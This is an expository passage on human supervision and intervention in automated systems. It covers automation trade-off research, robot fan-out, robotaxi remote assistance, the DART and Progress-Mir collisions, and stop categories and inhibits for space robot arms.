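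*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review, concludes that Bainbridge's ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the idea to the usual remedies, arguing that training, procedures, design and further automation can also make a problem worse. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post about software, applies Bainbridge's argument to offices where AI agents do the work and a person is supposed to monitor them and step in when something goes wrong.

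### Does more automation make recovery harder?

Some researchers call the trade-off between good routine performance and poor recovery the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments to test for this trade-off.

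The experiments used very different tasks, so the researchers compared rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the systems from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two orders agreed. Leaving ties aside, their measure was

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs of systems that come in the same order in both rankings and *D* is the number that come in opposite orders. A value of +1 means that the measured quantity rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it always fell. Because the calculation uses only order, it does not show how large the changes were.

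| What the experimenters measured | Average across the experiments | Telerobot experiment of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | +0.32 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | −0.34 | −0.41 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | −0.78 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | −0.63 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, although results differed between experiments. In five of the nine experiments that tested people after a breakdown, more automation made recovery worse. Li, Wickens and colleagues used a simulated robotic arm, and the meta-analysis included an early version of their results. Every significant change was in the expected direction, with better routine performance, less workload and lower situation awareness.

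The trade-off was much steeper when a computer went from analysing information to selecting the action. In experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. This suggests that people recover better if they have been choosing the actions themselves, even with a computer's help. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, which is weak support for a design rule.

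The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, so the results might not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different amounts of computer help. As the computer did more, the crews' situation awareness rose and they got no worse at handling failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

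Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant did not close but the computer system that guided the crews kept working. They also objected that the test of situation awareness asked which readings were important in a given state of the plant, when the crews needed to know what the readings were. The study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The crews' ratings of their own experience did support the lumberjack effect.

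The objection about the valve is the most serious, because a supervisor has to handle a fault in the plant differently from a fault in the automation. Good automation may help the supervisor understand a problem in the plant or, on a rover, sand that gives way under the wheels. But if the automation itself is wrong, as when a rover's software mistakes sand for rock, the supervisor has to notice the error. The nuclear experiment mostly concerns faults in the plant, and Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how far the laboratory results apply to real work.

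### How many robots one person can watch

Robot owners often want one person to supervise several robots, and the number a person can handle depends on how long each robot can manage without attention. Crandall and Goodrich, who compared divided attention to signal delay, plotted each robot's effectiveness against the time since an operator last attended to it. They wanted designs that kept effectiveness high for as long as possible. To measure neglect, they planned to have people steer a robot around a floor of their building while counting down from 3,653 by sevens, and to treat more subtractions as more neglect.

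*Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably before it needs attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person then takes to get it working again. *Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can keep working:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a small lunar rover needs 30 seconds of a supervisor's time and then explores alone for 270 seconds. In that time the supervisor can help nine other rovers, so the fan-out is 270 / 30 + 1, or 10. Doubling the neglect time to 540 seconds would raise the fan-out to 19, and so would halving the interaction time to 15 seconds. A clearer display may therefore help as much as a more capable robot.

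The calculation assumes that the robots need help one after another, with no gaps or overlaps. In this example each rover needs help a tenth of the time, so if those periods come at random, two or more of the ten will need help at once about 26 percent of the time. Waiting increases the overlap, because some rovers are still in the queue when others join it.

Adding the average wait to the interaction time gives a more cautious estimate. If a rover waits an average of 60 seconds while the supervisor finishes with another rover and then works out what this one was doing, fan-out falls to 270 / (30 + 60) + 1, or 4. It falls further when one problem affects several robots at once. If a faulty software update stopped all ten rovers, the last would wait four and a half minutes for help, even if the supervisor spent only 30 seconds on each.

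Crandall and Goodrich's interface could show the operator which of two robots needed service. For larger teams, they planned a queue that would pick out robots that had finished their tasks, were idle or might be stuck. A queue saves the supervisor from checking every robot in turn, but it covers only problems that software can detect, so it may never include a robot that is working normally but mapping the wrong crater.

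### The people behind robotaxis

Robotaxi companies now use this kind of arrangement on public roads. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week, which works out to less than two minutes of agent time per ride, including any time agents spend waiting for work.

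If every vehicle were on the road and every agent constantly busy, neglect time under the formula would be about 42 times interaction time. A car that needed 30 seconds of help would then need it about every 21 minutes. The true interval could be longer, because agents need some slack, or shorter, because some vehicles will be parked.

According to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*, Waymo's agents advise a car only when its software requests help, and the software can reject their advice. They do not passively monitor live video, so nobody is watching 43 cars. This spares people a long watch, but it relies on the software to detect when it needs help. If the software misreads a street without registering any uncertainty, it won't send a request.

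The companies also differ in what their remote staff may do. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour. Waymo said its staff had never done this on the road outside training. Techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026) reports that Tesla's remote workers have occasionally driven cars at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a compromising position without waiting for someone to reach it.

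China used to require much closer supervision. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) reports that the rule was roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, and that regulators have since loosened it. Concerns about both safety and taxi drivers' jobs influenced the rule, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many cars one person can supervise.

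To calculate fan-out for an American robotaxi company, an outsider would need to know how often its cars request help and how long each request takes. In February 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) sent seven companies 14 questions, including how often people intervene, which the companies refused to disclose. The following month, the office reported that safety practices varied across the industry and criticised the industry's "stunning lack of transparency".

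People in partly automated cars must keep watching the road while software does much of the driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, while others found that it demanded about as much mental effort as driving by hand. We can therefore infer little about how attentive a driver will be from their role as supervisor alone.

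### Helping people notice

One way to deal with the limits of human vigilance is to build systems that people don't have to watch constantly. NASA did this in tests of life-support equipment at the Johnson Space Center, which Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues describe in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*. In a 1997 test, four people lived in a closed habitat for 91 days while wheat in another chamber produced enough oxygen for one of them. Software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the chambers and sounded an alarm in the control room when it detected a condition that needed human help.

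In earlier tests, engineers watched the equipment constantly during two eight-hour shifts a day. With the new software, they usually spent six to eight hours a week at the console, plus six hours for each waste incineration and three for each planting and harvest. Even with an incineration every four days, this was less than a fifth of the earlier time.

In a later test, a system recovered drinking water from waste water for a year. One engineer was in charge each week, checking the system from an office three or four times a day and staying on call for problems. Software collected trends, control actions and faults so the engineer could quickly see what had happened since the last check. The software also kept monitoring the equipment when someone took manual control.

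People still had to deal with surprises, such as when microbes clogged the water processor and an engineer cleared it by hand. Schreckenghost and colleagues worried that engineers would lose the skill to handle such faults if they didn't practise, but did not measure whether this happened. Occasional checks suit a process that changes slowly, but would not help someone supervising a car that was drifting towards a kerb.

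Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events that a person must notice quickly, and even alarms to monitor other alarms, but warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also opposed making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

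Another remedy is to show what the automation is doing and why, which designers call *transparency*. The tablet used with Rollin' Justin did this by drawing the robot's estimate of each object's position over the live video. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that transparency helped people working with automation of individual components. A further experiment did not show the same benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures. This is discouraging for supervisors of advanced robots and AI agents, which increasingly carry out whole procedures themselves.

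Practice addresses the loss of skill more directly. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where this would be impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. Bainbridge thought it made little sense to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what to do in situations the instructions didn't cover.

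## Intervention and the time it takes

An *intervention* is any act by which a supervisor changes what a robot is doing, from a small correction to a full stop. Noticing a fault helps only if the supervisor can act before it causes damage. The time an intervention takes depends on how far away the robot is, how quickly it can stop and what the supervisor wants to change.

### What an intervention changes

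The smallest interventions change a *parameter*, a number the robot's software uses, such as the amount of wheel slip at which a rover must stop. Others change the plan. In 2004, one of the Spirit rover's wheels began drawing increasing current, a sign of damage. Sim and colleagues recount that engineers drove a test rover over imitation Martian sand until they found it could still manoeuvre in reverse.

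A supervisor can also change the robot's goal, as Perseverance's scientists did when they gave up a target because the rover's wheels were slipping too much. A supervisor can change the level of autonomy, as the rover's drivers did when they planned every path themselves for two months. A supervisor can also pause the robot, stop it or shut it down.

These interventions require different amounts of understanding. To correct a parameter, the supervisor has to know which number is wrong, and the rest of the software has to work. A supervisor can order a stop on the mere suspicion that something is wrong, so it is the quickest choice in an emergency, although it does not repair the fault.

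The time available for an intervention also depends on who starts it. Sim and colleagues say a supervisor intervenes when the plan is complete or the computer needs assistance. In the second case, the machine has detected its own problem and can often stop before it sends a request, as a robotaxi might. When a person notices a problem that the machine has not detected, the machine keeps going while the person works out what to do, so the person has limited time to act.

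### The timing condition

Engineers call the detection of faults and the response to them *fault management*. Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, in *Fault Management Metrics*, treat it as a control loop on top of the robot's ordinary ones. The loop has to finish its work before the failure spoils whatever it is meant to protect. For a supervisor on Earth, this means

*H* > *d* + *n* + *c* + *u* + *s*

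where *H* is the time from the first sign of trouble to the harm, *d* is the time the sign takes to reach Earth, *n* the time the supervisor takes to notice it, *c* the time to choose a response, *u* the time the command takes to reach the robot, and *s* the time the robot takes to stop.

Suppose a rover is moving at 4.2 centimetres per second, about Perseverance's top speed, and its camera first shows a ledge 3 metres ahead. The rover will reach the ledge in 71 seconds. Suppose also, as in the table, that a supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice the ledge and 10 more to decide, and that the wheels take 1 second to stop.

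| | Moon, supervisor on Earth | Mars, supervisor on Earth | Rover's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, both ways | 2.6 s | 1,200 s (ten minutes each way) | none |
| Noticing and deciding | 20 s | 20 s | 1 s |
| Stopping | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 23.6 s | 1,221 s | 2 s |
| Distance rolled | 1.0 m | 51 m | 8 cm |

On the Moon, the supervisor can stop the rover with 2 metres to spare. Most of the delay is the time the supervisor takes to notice and decide, so an alarm or a clearer display would help. On Mars, the rover rolls about 50 metres while the signals travel. A supervisor who noticed and decided instantly would stop it only 84 centimetres sooner.

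The rover could drive more slowly to give the supervisor time. With a 3-metre view, it would have to stay below 2.5 millimetres per second, or about 9 metres an hour. It could instead look farther ahead, but it would have to recognise a ledge from more than 51 metres away. Some hazards, such as soft sand under a firm-looking crust, may be undetectable until a wheel sinks in.

A rover that drives at a useful speed on Mars therefore has to detect hazards and stop by itself. Stopping before the ledge extends *H* from about a minute to as long as the rover can safely stay there. The supervisor can then take a day to choose a way around.

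A rover can get into trouble if it fails to detect a hazard. In *Unique Considerations for Human-Robotic Interaction in Human Spaceflight*, Marquez describes how Opportunity got stuck in a sand dune on its 446th Martian day and engineers needed a month to get it out. Marquez suggests that they may have expected too much of the rover's abilities. They had time to rescue it because a stuck rover's situation does not usually worsen while engineers plan.

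Automatic protection also has to get several steps right in a row. *Fault Management Metrics* multiplies the chances that the system covers the fault at all, detects it, diagnoses it, selects the correct response and carries it out. If each of the five steps works 95 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked, all five work only 77 percent of the time.

Every added detector can also fail. A broken sensor may report a fault that does not exist, and the automatic response can lead to lost data or even end the mission.

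### Safe modes, timers and waiting points

A *safe state* is one in which a robot can wait without causing or suffering harm. For a rover on level ground, standing still is usually enough. A spacecraft must keep its batteries charged, its equipment warm and its radio working. In *safe mode*, it typically switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth.

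Safe mode is simple because the software often cannot identify the fault. For example, a satellite that turns too slowly may have a stuck thruster valve, debris in a fuel line or a valve that closed by mistake. Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues point out that one detector can catch all of these faults by measuring the rate of turn, and that the satellite can respond by switching to another set of thrusters. For NASA's Space Launch System rocket, engineers identified more than 16,000 ways something could fail but only about 1,300 resulting scenarios that could lose the mission. They could reduce these to slightly more than 100 cases for analysis.

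A spacecraft in safe mode still needs a working radio to receive help. A *command-loss timer* helps it recover if the radio fails. The timer counts down and restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If it reaches zero, the spacecraft treats the silence as a fault and tries other equipment, such as a backup receiver.

The timer runs out whether the receiver has broken or the team has forgotten to send a command. In April 1978 controllers went a week without sending Voyager 2 a command, so its timer ran out and it switched to its backup receiver, which turned out to have a fault. The spacecraft switched back to its main receiver, but that soon failed permanently, and controllers have had to use the damaged backup ever since. A timer set to one week would also run out while the Sun was disrupting signals to Mars, so the team has to lengthen it beforehand.

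Robots that people steer directly need much shorter timers. If a joystick's commands stop arriving, the robot should stop within a fraction of a second instead of continuing to follow the last one. Surveyor's two-second motor commands gave its scoop similar protection. But a robot should stop only where it can safely stand still, which may not be true of a car on a railway crossing.

Mission planners can also build in *waiting points*, where the robot stops until a person tells it to continue. Each one adds a delay of at least a signal's round trip, so planners would normally use them just before a risky or irreversible step. If the link fails, the robot stays where it is, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

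### DART: no way to send a command

In 2005 NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, to approach the satellite MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without help. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the spacecraft could not receive commands from the ground, which its designers considered consistent with a demonstration of autonomy. Its plan included holds at chosen points near the satellite, but its software mostly followed a fixed, timed sequence, and nobody on the ground could extend a hold.

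Controllers noticed irregularities in DART's navigation during the first eight hours. When it began its final approach, they saw that it was using far too much fuel and realised that the mission would probably end early, but they could not intervene. Slightly less than 11 hours after launch, DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation system calculated that it was 130 metres away and backing off.

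Several small errors caused the trouble. One of DART's satellite-navigation receivers measured the spacecraft's speed wrongly by about 0.6 metres per second. Whenever the software's estimate of DART's position differed too much from the measured position, the software discarded the estimate and started again with the faulty speed, so the new estimate went wrong too. This happened about every three minutes, and the thrusters kept firing to correct the resulting errors.

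Late in development, engineers had changed a setting called the *gain*, which controlled how heavily the software relied on measurements instead of its own estimates. They did not test the change properly. The investigators found that the original setting would have stopped the cycle.

DART also carried a laser sensor that could have measured the true distance. The software would start using those measurements only after the spacecraft passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. Its collision-avoidance system activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before the impact, but it relied on the same faulty navigation data. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have a collision sensor completely independent of their main navigation sensors.

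A command link would have given the controllers a good chance to prevent the collision. They had seen the first signs of trouble more than two hours earlier, and signals to low orbit take seconds at most. They could hardly have known which setting to correct, since the investigators needed tests and simulations to find it, but they could have ordered DART to leave anyway. Its departure manoeuvre worked as planned after the collision, so it would probably have worked before.

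Even with a command link, the controllers might have decided to continue, because they expected DART to run out of fuel and did not yet know that it had hit anything. NASA's published recommendations cover testing, reviews, training and sensors, but do not include adding a command link.

### Progress and Mir: too little information

Eight years earlier, on 25 June 1997, the uncrewed supply ship Progress hit the Russian space station Mir during a test. The station's commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, had full control of Progress and was steering it remotely, but could not avoid the collision. *Collision in Space*, an account from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes how the test left him with too little information to judge the approach.

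Progress normally docked automatically, using a radar system called Kurs that came from Ukraine. After the Soviet Union broke up, Kurs became expensive and its supply became uncertain, so Russian controllers wanted to test a manual system called TORU at longer range. With TORU, a cosmonaut on the station steered the ship with hand controls while watching a television picture from the ship's camera. Normal flight rules required a crew to abandon a docking if Kurs failed when the ship was more than a kilometre from the station, but the tests started at several times that distance.

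In the first test, in March 1997, Tsibliyev's screen showed no picture. He abandoned the docking and steered Progress past the station with the help of crew members at the windows, who guessed that it missed by 30 to 200 metres. Controllers suspected that the radar had interfered with the picture, so they switched the radar off for the next test, which also removed the measurements of distance and speed.

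Tsibliyev took control on 25 June, when Progress was about 6 kilometres away and approaching at an estimated 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. He had to judge the spacecraft's speed from how quickly the image of Mir grew on a low-contrast screen, against a background of moving clouds. Even in good conditions, people can detect a change in speed only when it reaches about 5 percent. He had last practised on a simulator four months earlier. Controllers had also told him to save fuel, which discouraged braking.

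He realised that the ship was coming in too fast when it was about 250 metres away, roughly a minute before the impact. He braked continuously and tried to steer below the station, but Progress hit it at about 3 metres per second. If the ship slowed down steadily, it was moving at about 5.3 metres per second when he began to brake and needed about 365 metres to stop. By this rough estimate, braking some 20 seconds earlier would have stopped it in time.

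Noticing the problem and stopping a 7-tonne ship took nearly all the time, and signal delay added very little. Later simulations showed that the ship would have missed the station with many other manoeuvres, or with none at all. An intervention can therefore fail because it comes too late or because it makes things worse, and the operator may be unable to tell which is happening.

The crew had also slept badly, and Tsibliyev had gotten two days of rest in four months. Their pay depended partly on completing planned tasks, which gave them a reason not to abandon a docking. *Collision in Space* does not work out how much each factor contributed. When cosmonauts repeated the approach in simulators, some also missed the docking port or hit the station, although many of those simulations made the ship harder to control than it had been.

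The crew's next intervention worked. The collision had punctured the Spektr module, and they had about 28 minutes before falling air pressure would force them to leave the station. The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, had seen the impact through a window, so they did not have to search for the leak. They cut the cables running through Spektr's hatch and sealed it about 11 minutes after the collision.

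### When people override the automation

TORU itself could work well as a backup for a known fault, which is the use its designers had intended. NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026) reports that in March 2026 cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov used it to dock a Progress ship by hand at the International Space Station after one of the ship's automatic docking antennas failed to unfold.

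People have also had to overcome a machine's protections. In 2024 two astronauts were approaching the station in Boeing's Starliner when its automatic fault logic shut off five thrusters, leaving the capsule unable to move forward and with limited control over its orientation. According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*, troubleshooting during the flight recovered four of the five, and Starliner docked. The Space Review reports that NASA's investigation praised the decision to continue, because backing off for another attempt or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse.

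Engineers can also intervene before an emergency. Spirit's landing on Mars in January 2004 did not go quite as engineers had predicted, so they updated the flight path and software of its twin, Opportunity, shortly before it landed. Sim and colleagues report speculation that Opportunity would have crashed without the update. Nobody could have steered it during the descent, because any command from Earth would have arrived too late.

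A crew on board a lander has no such delay, which is one reason the argument over manual landings has lasted so long. Early in the design of Apollo, engineers thought they could automate the spacecraft so fully that astronauts would only have to decide whether to abort in an emergency. The astronauts fought for more control. But too much manual control would have overloaded them, and quick human corrections can be dangerous. Engineers added a filter to stop Shuttle pilots from causing oscillations, but the problem returned on an early mission and they had to adjust the controls again.

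The dispute now extends to the landers NASA is buying to return astronauts to the Moon. NASA requires crewed vehicles to offer manual control in every phase of flight. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* reports that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's Starship lander meets this requirement during descent. According to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), the inspector general warned in March that automation might become the only way to land if the two did not settle the matter before a major design review. Avoiding that outcome could then require a late and costly redesign.

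NASA has waived the requirement before, for SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, but the company had already flown a cargo version for years. Starship will not have a comparable record when it first lands a crew. It is also 171 feet tall, compared with 23 feet for the Apollo landers, and the inspector general worries that it could tip over on rough ground. An astronaut who took over near the surface would have to judge the slope and the ship's sideways drift from a cabin at the top, with little time to correct a mistake. Manual control would help only if the crew had the instruments and practice to land the ship better than the computer could.

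## The human disabler: stop buttons, inhibits and destruct commands

Stopping a machine usually takes much less skill than steering it, as an astronaut must do after taking over a lander. *Disabler* here means a person with the authority and the means to make a machine stop working. It is not a standard engineering term. Most disablers also operate or supervise the machine, but a few have had little other work, such as the officers at American launch ranges who watched each rocket and blew it up if it endangered the public.

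### What a disabler needs

A disabler must have the authority to stop the machine, have a working channel to it, and know when to use that channel, and the machine must be built so that it cannot override the command. DART's controllers had no such channel. On Mir, Tsibliyev had a working brake but realised too late that he needed it, so a second brake control would not have helped him.

Formal authority to intervene can be weaker in practice, as it was for the Mir crew, whose pay gave them a reason not to abandon a docking.

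A machine can fail the last condition without having aims of its own. Waymo's cars can reject advice from remote staff, so giving advice does not make someone a car's disabler. A frozen program that no longer reads its commands cannot be stopped by them.

### Stopping a robot that is holding a satellite

Suppose a robot arm on a spacecraft is moving a 1,000-kilogram satellite towards its cradle at 5 centimetres per second, and the operator sees that something is wrong. The operator might prevent the arm's next action, pause the arm, cut its power or destroy it.

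Prevention uses a barrier put in place before the action begins. An open switch in the gripper's release circuit, for example, keeps the gripper from releasing the satellite too early. Parsons and Kearsley found that the factory robots of 1981 relied heavily on such barriers. The jaws of a metal press would not close until the robot had withdrawn its hand. A barrier doesn't require anyone to react quickly, but it covers only the actions a designer foresaw and does not stop a satellite that is already moving.

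To pause the arm, its computer uses the motors to slow the satellite and then hold it still. This is usually the gentlest choice, but it depends on the computer, sensors and motors, any of which may be causing the trouble.

Removing power guarantees that the motors cannot push any more, but the satellite keeps its momentum. If nothing brakes the joints, it drifts another 3 metres in the next minute and drags the arm along. If the gripper needs motor power to hold on, the satellite may also come loose. Brakes that clamp at once prevent the drift but cause a jolt. The average force needed to stop a mass *m* moving at speed *v* in time *t* is

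*F* = *m* *v* / *t*

Stopping this satellite in 2 seconds takes 25 newtons, and stopping it in a tenth of a second takes 500. Cutting the power could therefore be the most dangerous of the quick choices, depending on what the brakes and gripper do without it. On Earth, an arm without brakes would drop its load if its power were cut.

Destroying the arm would scatter debris around the spacecraft and its crew, so the nearest sensible equivalent is to jettison the arm. Destruction suits a machine that is far from people now but will be more dangerous if it reaches them intact, as an off-course rocket may be.

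### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Engineers on Earth face the same choice when they fit a stop button. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the motors' power.

| Category | How the machine stops | The arm with the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses motor power at once | Brakes clamp with a jolt; without brakes, the satellite drifts |
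| 1 | It comes to rest under power, then loses power | Motors stop the satellite gently, then brakes hold it |
| 2 | It comes to rest and keeps its power | Motors stop the satellite gently and go on holding it |

The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 leaves the motors live, so a fault could start them again while someone is reaching into the machine. Category 1 looks best for the satellite, but it relies on the motors and their controller working while the arm slows down. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a set interval, whether or not the arm has stopped.

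They also keep the stop circuit independent of the computer that moves the arm, because one fault in that computer could both cause a dangerous movement and block the command to stop it. A button that opens a relay in the motors' power supply works even if the program has frozen. Current flows through the stop circuit while the machine runs, so a broken wire stops the machine just as the button does. Some modern machines use a second computer for these functions, but it has to detect its own faults and keep working when the first one fails.

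### Three inhibits for a catastrophe

A stop button acts on a movement that has already begun. That might be too late for hazards that could destroy a Space Shuttle, so NASA relied mainly on prevention. NASA's *Safety Policy and Requirements for Payloads Using the Space Transportation System (STS)* (1980) defines an *inhibit* as "a design feature that prevents operation of a function". An open switch or a closed fuel valve would qualify. Inhibits are independent if no single event can remove more than one of them.

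The rules required two independent inhibits for any function that could damage the Shuttle's equipment or force the crew into emergency procedures. They required at least three if the function could seriously injure people or destroy the Shuttle, so that any two could fail without causing a disaster. One of the three had to block radio commands, so a stray or mistaken signal could not set off the function by itself.

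The independence of the inhibits matters more than their number. If each of three inhibits had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together once in a billion cases. If a single event, such as a short circuit, had a 1 in 100,000 chance of removing all three, it would be 10,000 times as likely as three separate failures, and a fourth inhibit on the same circuit would barely reduce the risk.

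The rules required a satellite's solid-fuel rocket motor to have a mechanical barrier in its explosive ignition train and at least two further inhibits, because firing in the payload bay would be catastrophic. After release, the satellite had to coast for at least 45 minutes at a minimum of one foot per second, which put it at least 820 metres away before ignition. If it could not wait that long, the crew needed a radio command to hold off the firing. A liquid-fuel engine needed three valves in series, and at least one had to close by itself if it lost its opening signal.

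The crew or ground controllers generally had to be able to check at least two of the three inhibits, unless the circuits had no power until the satellite was a safe distance away. NASA required designers to try to remove a hazard first, then control it with automatic devices, and only then turn to warnings and emergency controls. It also asked them to minimise their reliance on astronauts to detect and handle hazards that left little time to respond.

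A charge that destroys a machine on command is also a hazard, so the rules allowed destruct systems on Shuttle cargo only with special approval and the same inhibits. Each inhibit makes an accidental explosion less likely, but it also adds a step that can fail when the disabler means to destroy the machine. If each of three inhibits opens correctly 99 percent of the time, the command gets through about 97 percent of the time.

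### How to stop the Shuttle's arm

Astronauts had several ways to stop the Shuttle's 50-foot arm, which could carry loads of up to 65,000 pounds. NASA's *PDRS Malfunction Workbook* (1988), a training manual for the arm, states that the operator could stop it at any time and was ultimately responsible for avoiding collisions.

In normal operation, the operator stopped the motion by letting go of the hand controllers, and the software slowed the joints and held them in position. This was the smoothest stop, close to a category 2 stop in modern terms. The brakes were "the most positive and sure method", and a flight rule required crews to use them in a contingency. They needed power to stay open, so a loss of power clamped them onto the motor shafts. The brake switch also cut off commands to the motors.

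Another switch started a process called *safing*, which ordered every joint to a speed of zero. One version of the order travelled over the arm's ordinary data link and another along a separate wire, in case the link or the electronics that controlled it had failed. If safing failed, the operator was to switch off the arm's power, since an unpowered motor could not respond even to a false command.

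The operator also had to know which control would work. An astronaut who met the other conditions for a disabler could still lose time by reaching for the wrong switch. In *direct drive*, a backup mode that applied a fixed voltage to one joint at a time, the brake switch was already on, and each joint's brake lifted only while the operator was driving that joint. If the joint kept moving after the operator released the drive switch, the brake switch was no use, and the operator had to turn the mode knob instead.

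Simulations of the worst failures showed that the end of the arm could travel many feet after the operator noticed the problem and responded. The arm therefore also had automatic checks. For example, the computer applied the brakes if a joint's measured speed differed too much from the commanded speed.

A stopped arm could still endanger the crew. If it stuck out of the payload bay, the doors could not close and the Shuttle could not return to Earth. NASA designed the system so that after any failure, the crew could release the satellite and then either stow or jettison the arm. If the hand failed to open, they could jettison the arm and satellite together. A guillotine cut the bundle of wires at the shoulder.

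Jorgensen and Bains, in *SRMS History, Evolution and Lessons Learned*, count 91 missions with the shuttle's arm and three failures in orbit, only one of which kept a crew from completing its mission. On STS-41B, a wrist motor failure disabled all the main control modes, and the satellite the crew had meant to deploy stayed in the bay. After another of the failures, the crew drove the elbow in backup mode and finished the job.

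### The Flight Telerobotic Servicer

NASA tried to build a much more thorough system of stops into the Flight Telerobotic Servicer, a space station robot that never flew. A congressional subcommittee asked for the robot in June 1986, partly to help the American robotics industry. Astronauts would steer it at first, and later versions would do more of the work themselves. *The Development Test Flight of the Flight Telerobotic Servicer*, by Andary, Spidaliere and Sosnay, gives December 1991 as the planned date of the first test, in which a single arm would work on a panel of practice tasks in the Shuttle's payload bay.

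The operator could switch the arm off at any time. Chladek and Craver, in *Robotic Technologies of the Flight Telerobotic Servicer (FTS) Including Fault Tolerance*, describe a separate communication line that connected the arm's controllers to its power supply and carried only shutdown signals. When the power went off, springs closed the brakes. The arm's computers compared commands and sensor readings with set limits, and a redundant computer repeated the most important checks.

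The quickest automatic shutdown took 11 milliseconds. Others took 30 to 206 milliseconds, or up to 4 seconds for overheating, which develops slowly. The unloaded arm had to be able to move at 61 centimetres per second or faster. At that speed, its tip would travel 7 millimetres before the quickest shutdown began and 30 centimetres before a person with a half-second reaction time pressed the button. The manual stop therefore could not be the main defence against a runaway joint, but it still covered dangers that no sensor measured.

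The arm's stopping distance depended on its speed and the mass it carried. Carter and Rad, in *A Hazard Control System for Robot Manipulators*, describe how the designers divided the space around each object into four zones. In the outermost zone the arm moved normally, and in the next it had to slow down. At the edge of the third it made a *soft stop*, holding its position under power with the brakes off. At the edge of the innermost zone the computer cut the power. To touch the object on purpose, the operator had to disable both inner boundaries. During contact, limits on speed and force were the main protection.

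The gripper dealt well with the problem of the satellite. Each of its two brakes could hold 50 pounds, and the greatest expected load was 30. Both closed if the power failed, so an emergency shutdown left the object in the robot's hand. To make the gripper let go, an astronaut had to turn on power to the brakes with a switch in the cabin, then release one brake from a laptop and the other from the hand controller. If the gripper jammed, a spacewalker could unbolt its fingers.

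If the computer failed, the astronaut could fold the arm away with a hardwired backup that moved one joint at a time, very slowly. The automatic shutdown did not work in this mode, so the astronaut had to watch the arm and cut its power by hand if necessary. If the arm still did not fold, the crew could jettison the robot with the Shuttle's arm or go outside to deal with it.

These protections made the robot harder to build. NASA's *Advancing Automation and Robotics Technology for the Space Station Freedom* (1992) calls safety the largest single influence on the design. The two brakes made the gripper bigger and more complex, and the duplicate circuits required more wires inside the arm. The extra checks slowed the control loop, which missed its 20-millisecond target, so the operator had a less crisp feel for what the arm was touching. The Shuttle's older arm had avoided some of these problems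 because it flew with many exemptions from the safety rules and moved slowly along planned paths. NASA had tightened the rules after the Challenger accident in 1986.

NASA removed the Servicer from the station programme in January 1991 because of budget limits, and ended most of the work that September. The test system was 71 percent complete, and the government had spent more than $200 million. NASA attributes the decision to the budget and the lack of a clearly defined mission or user. A House committee argued that the robot no longer had a purpose once it was removed from the station, while a Senate committee wanted to fund it in full.

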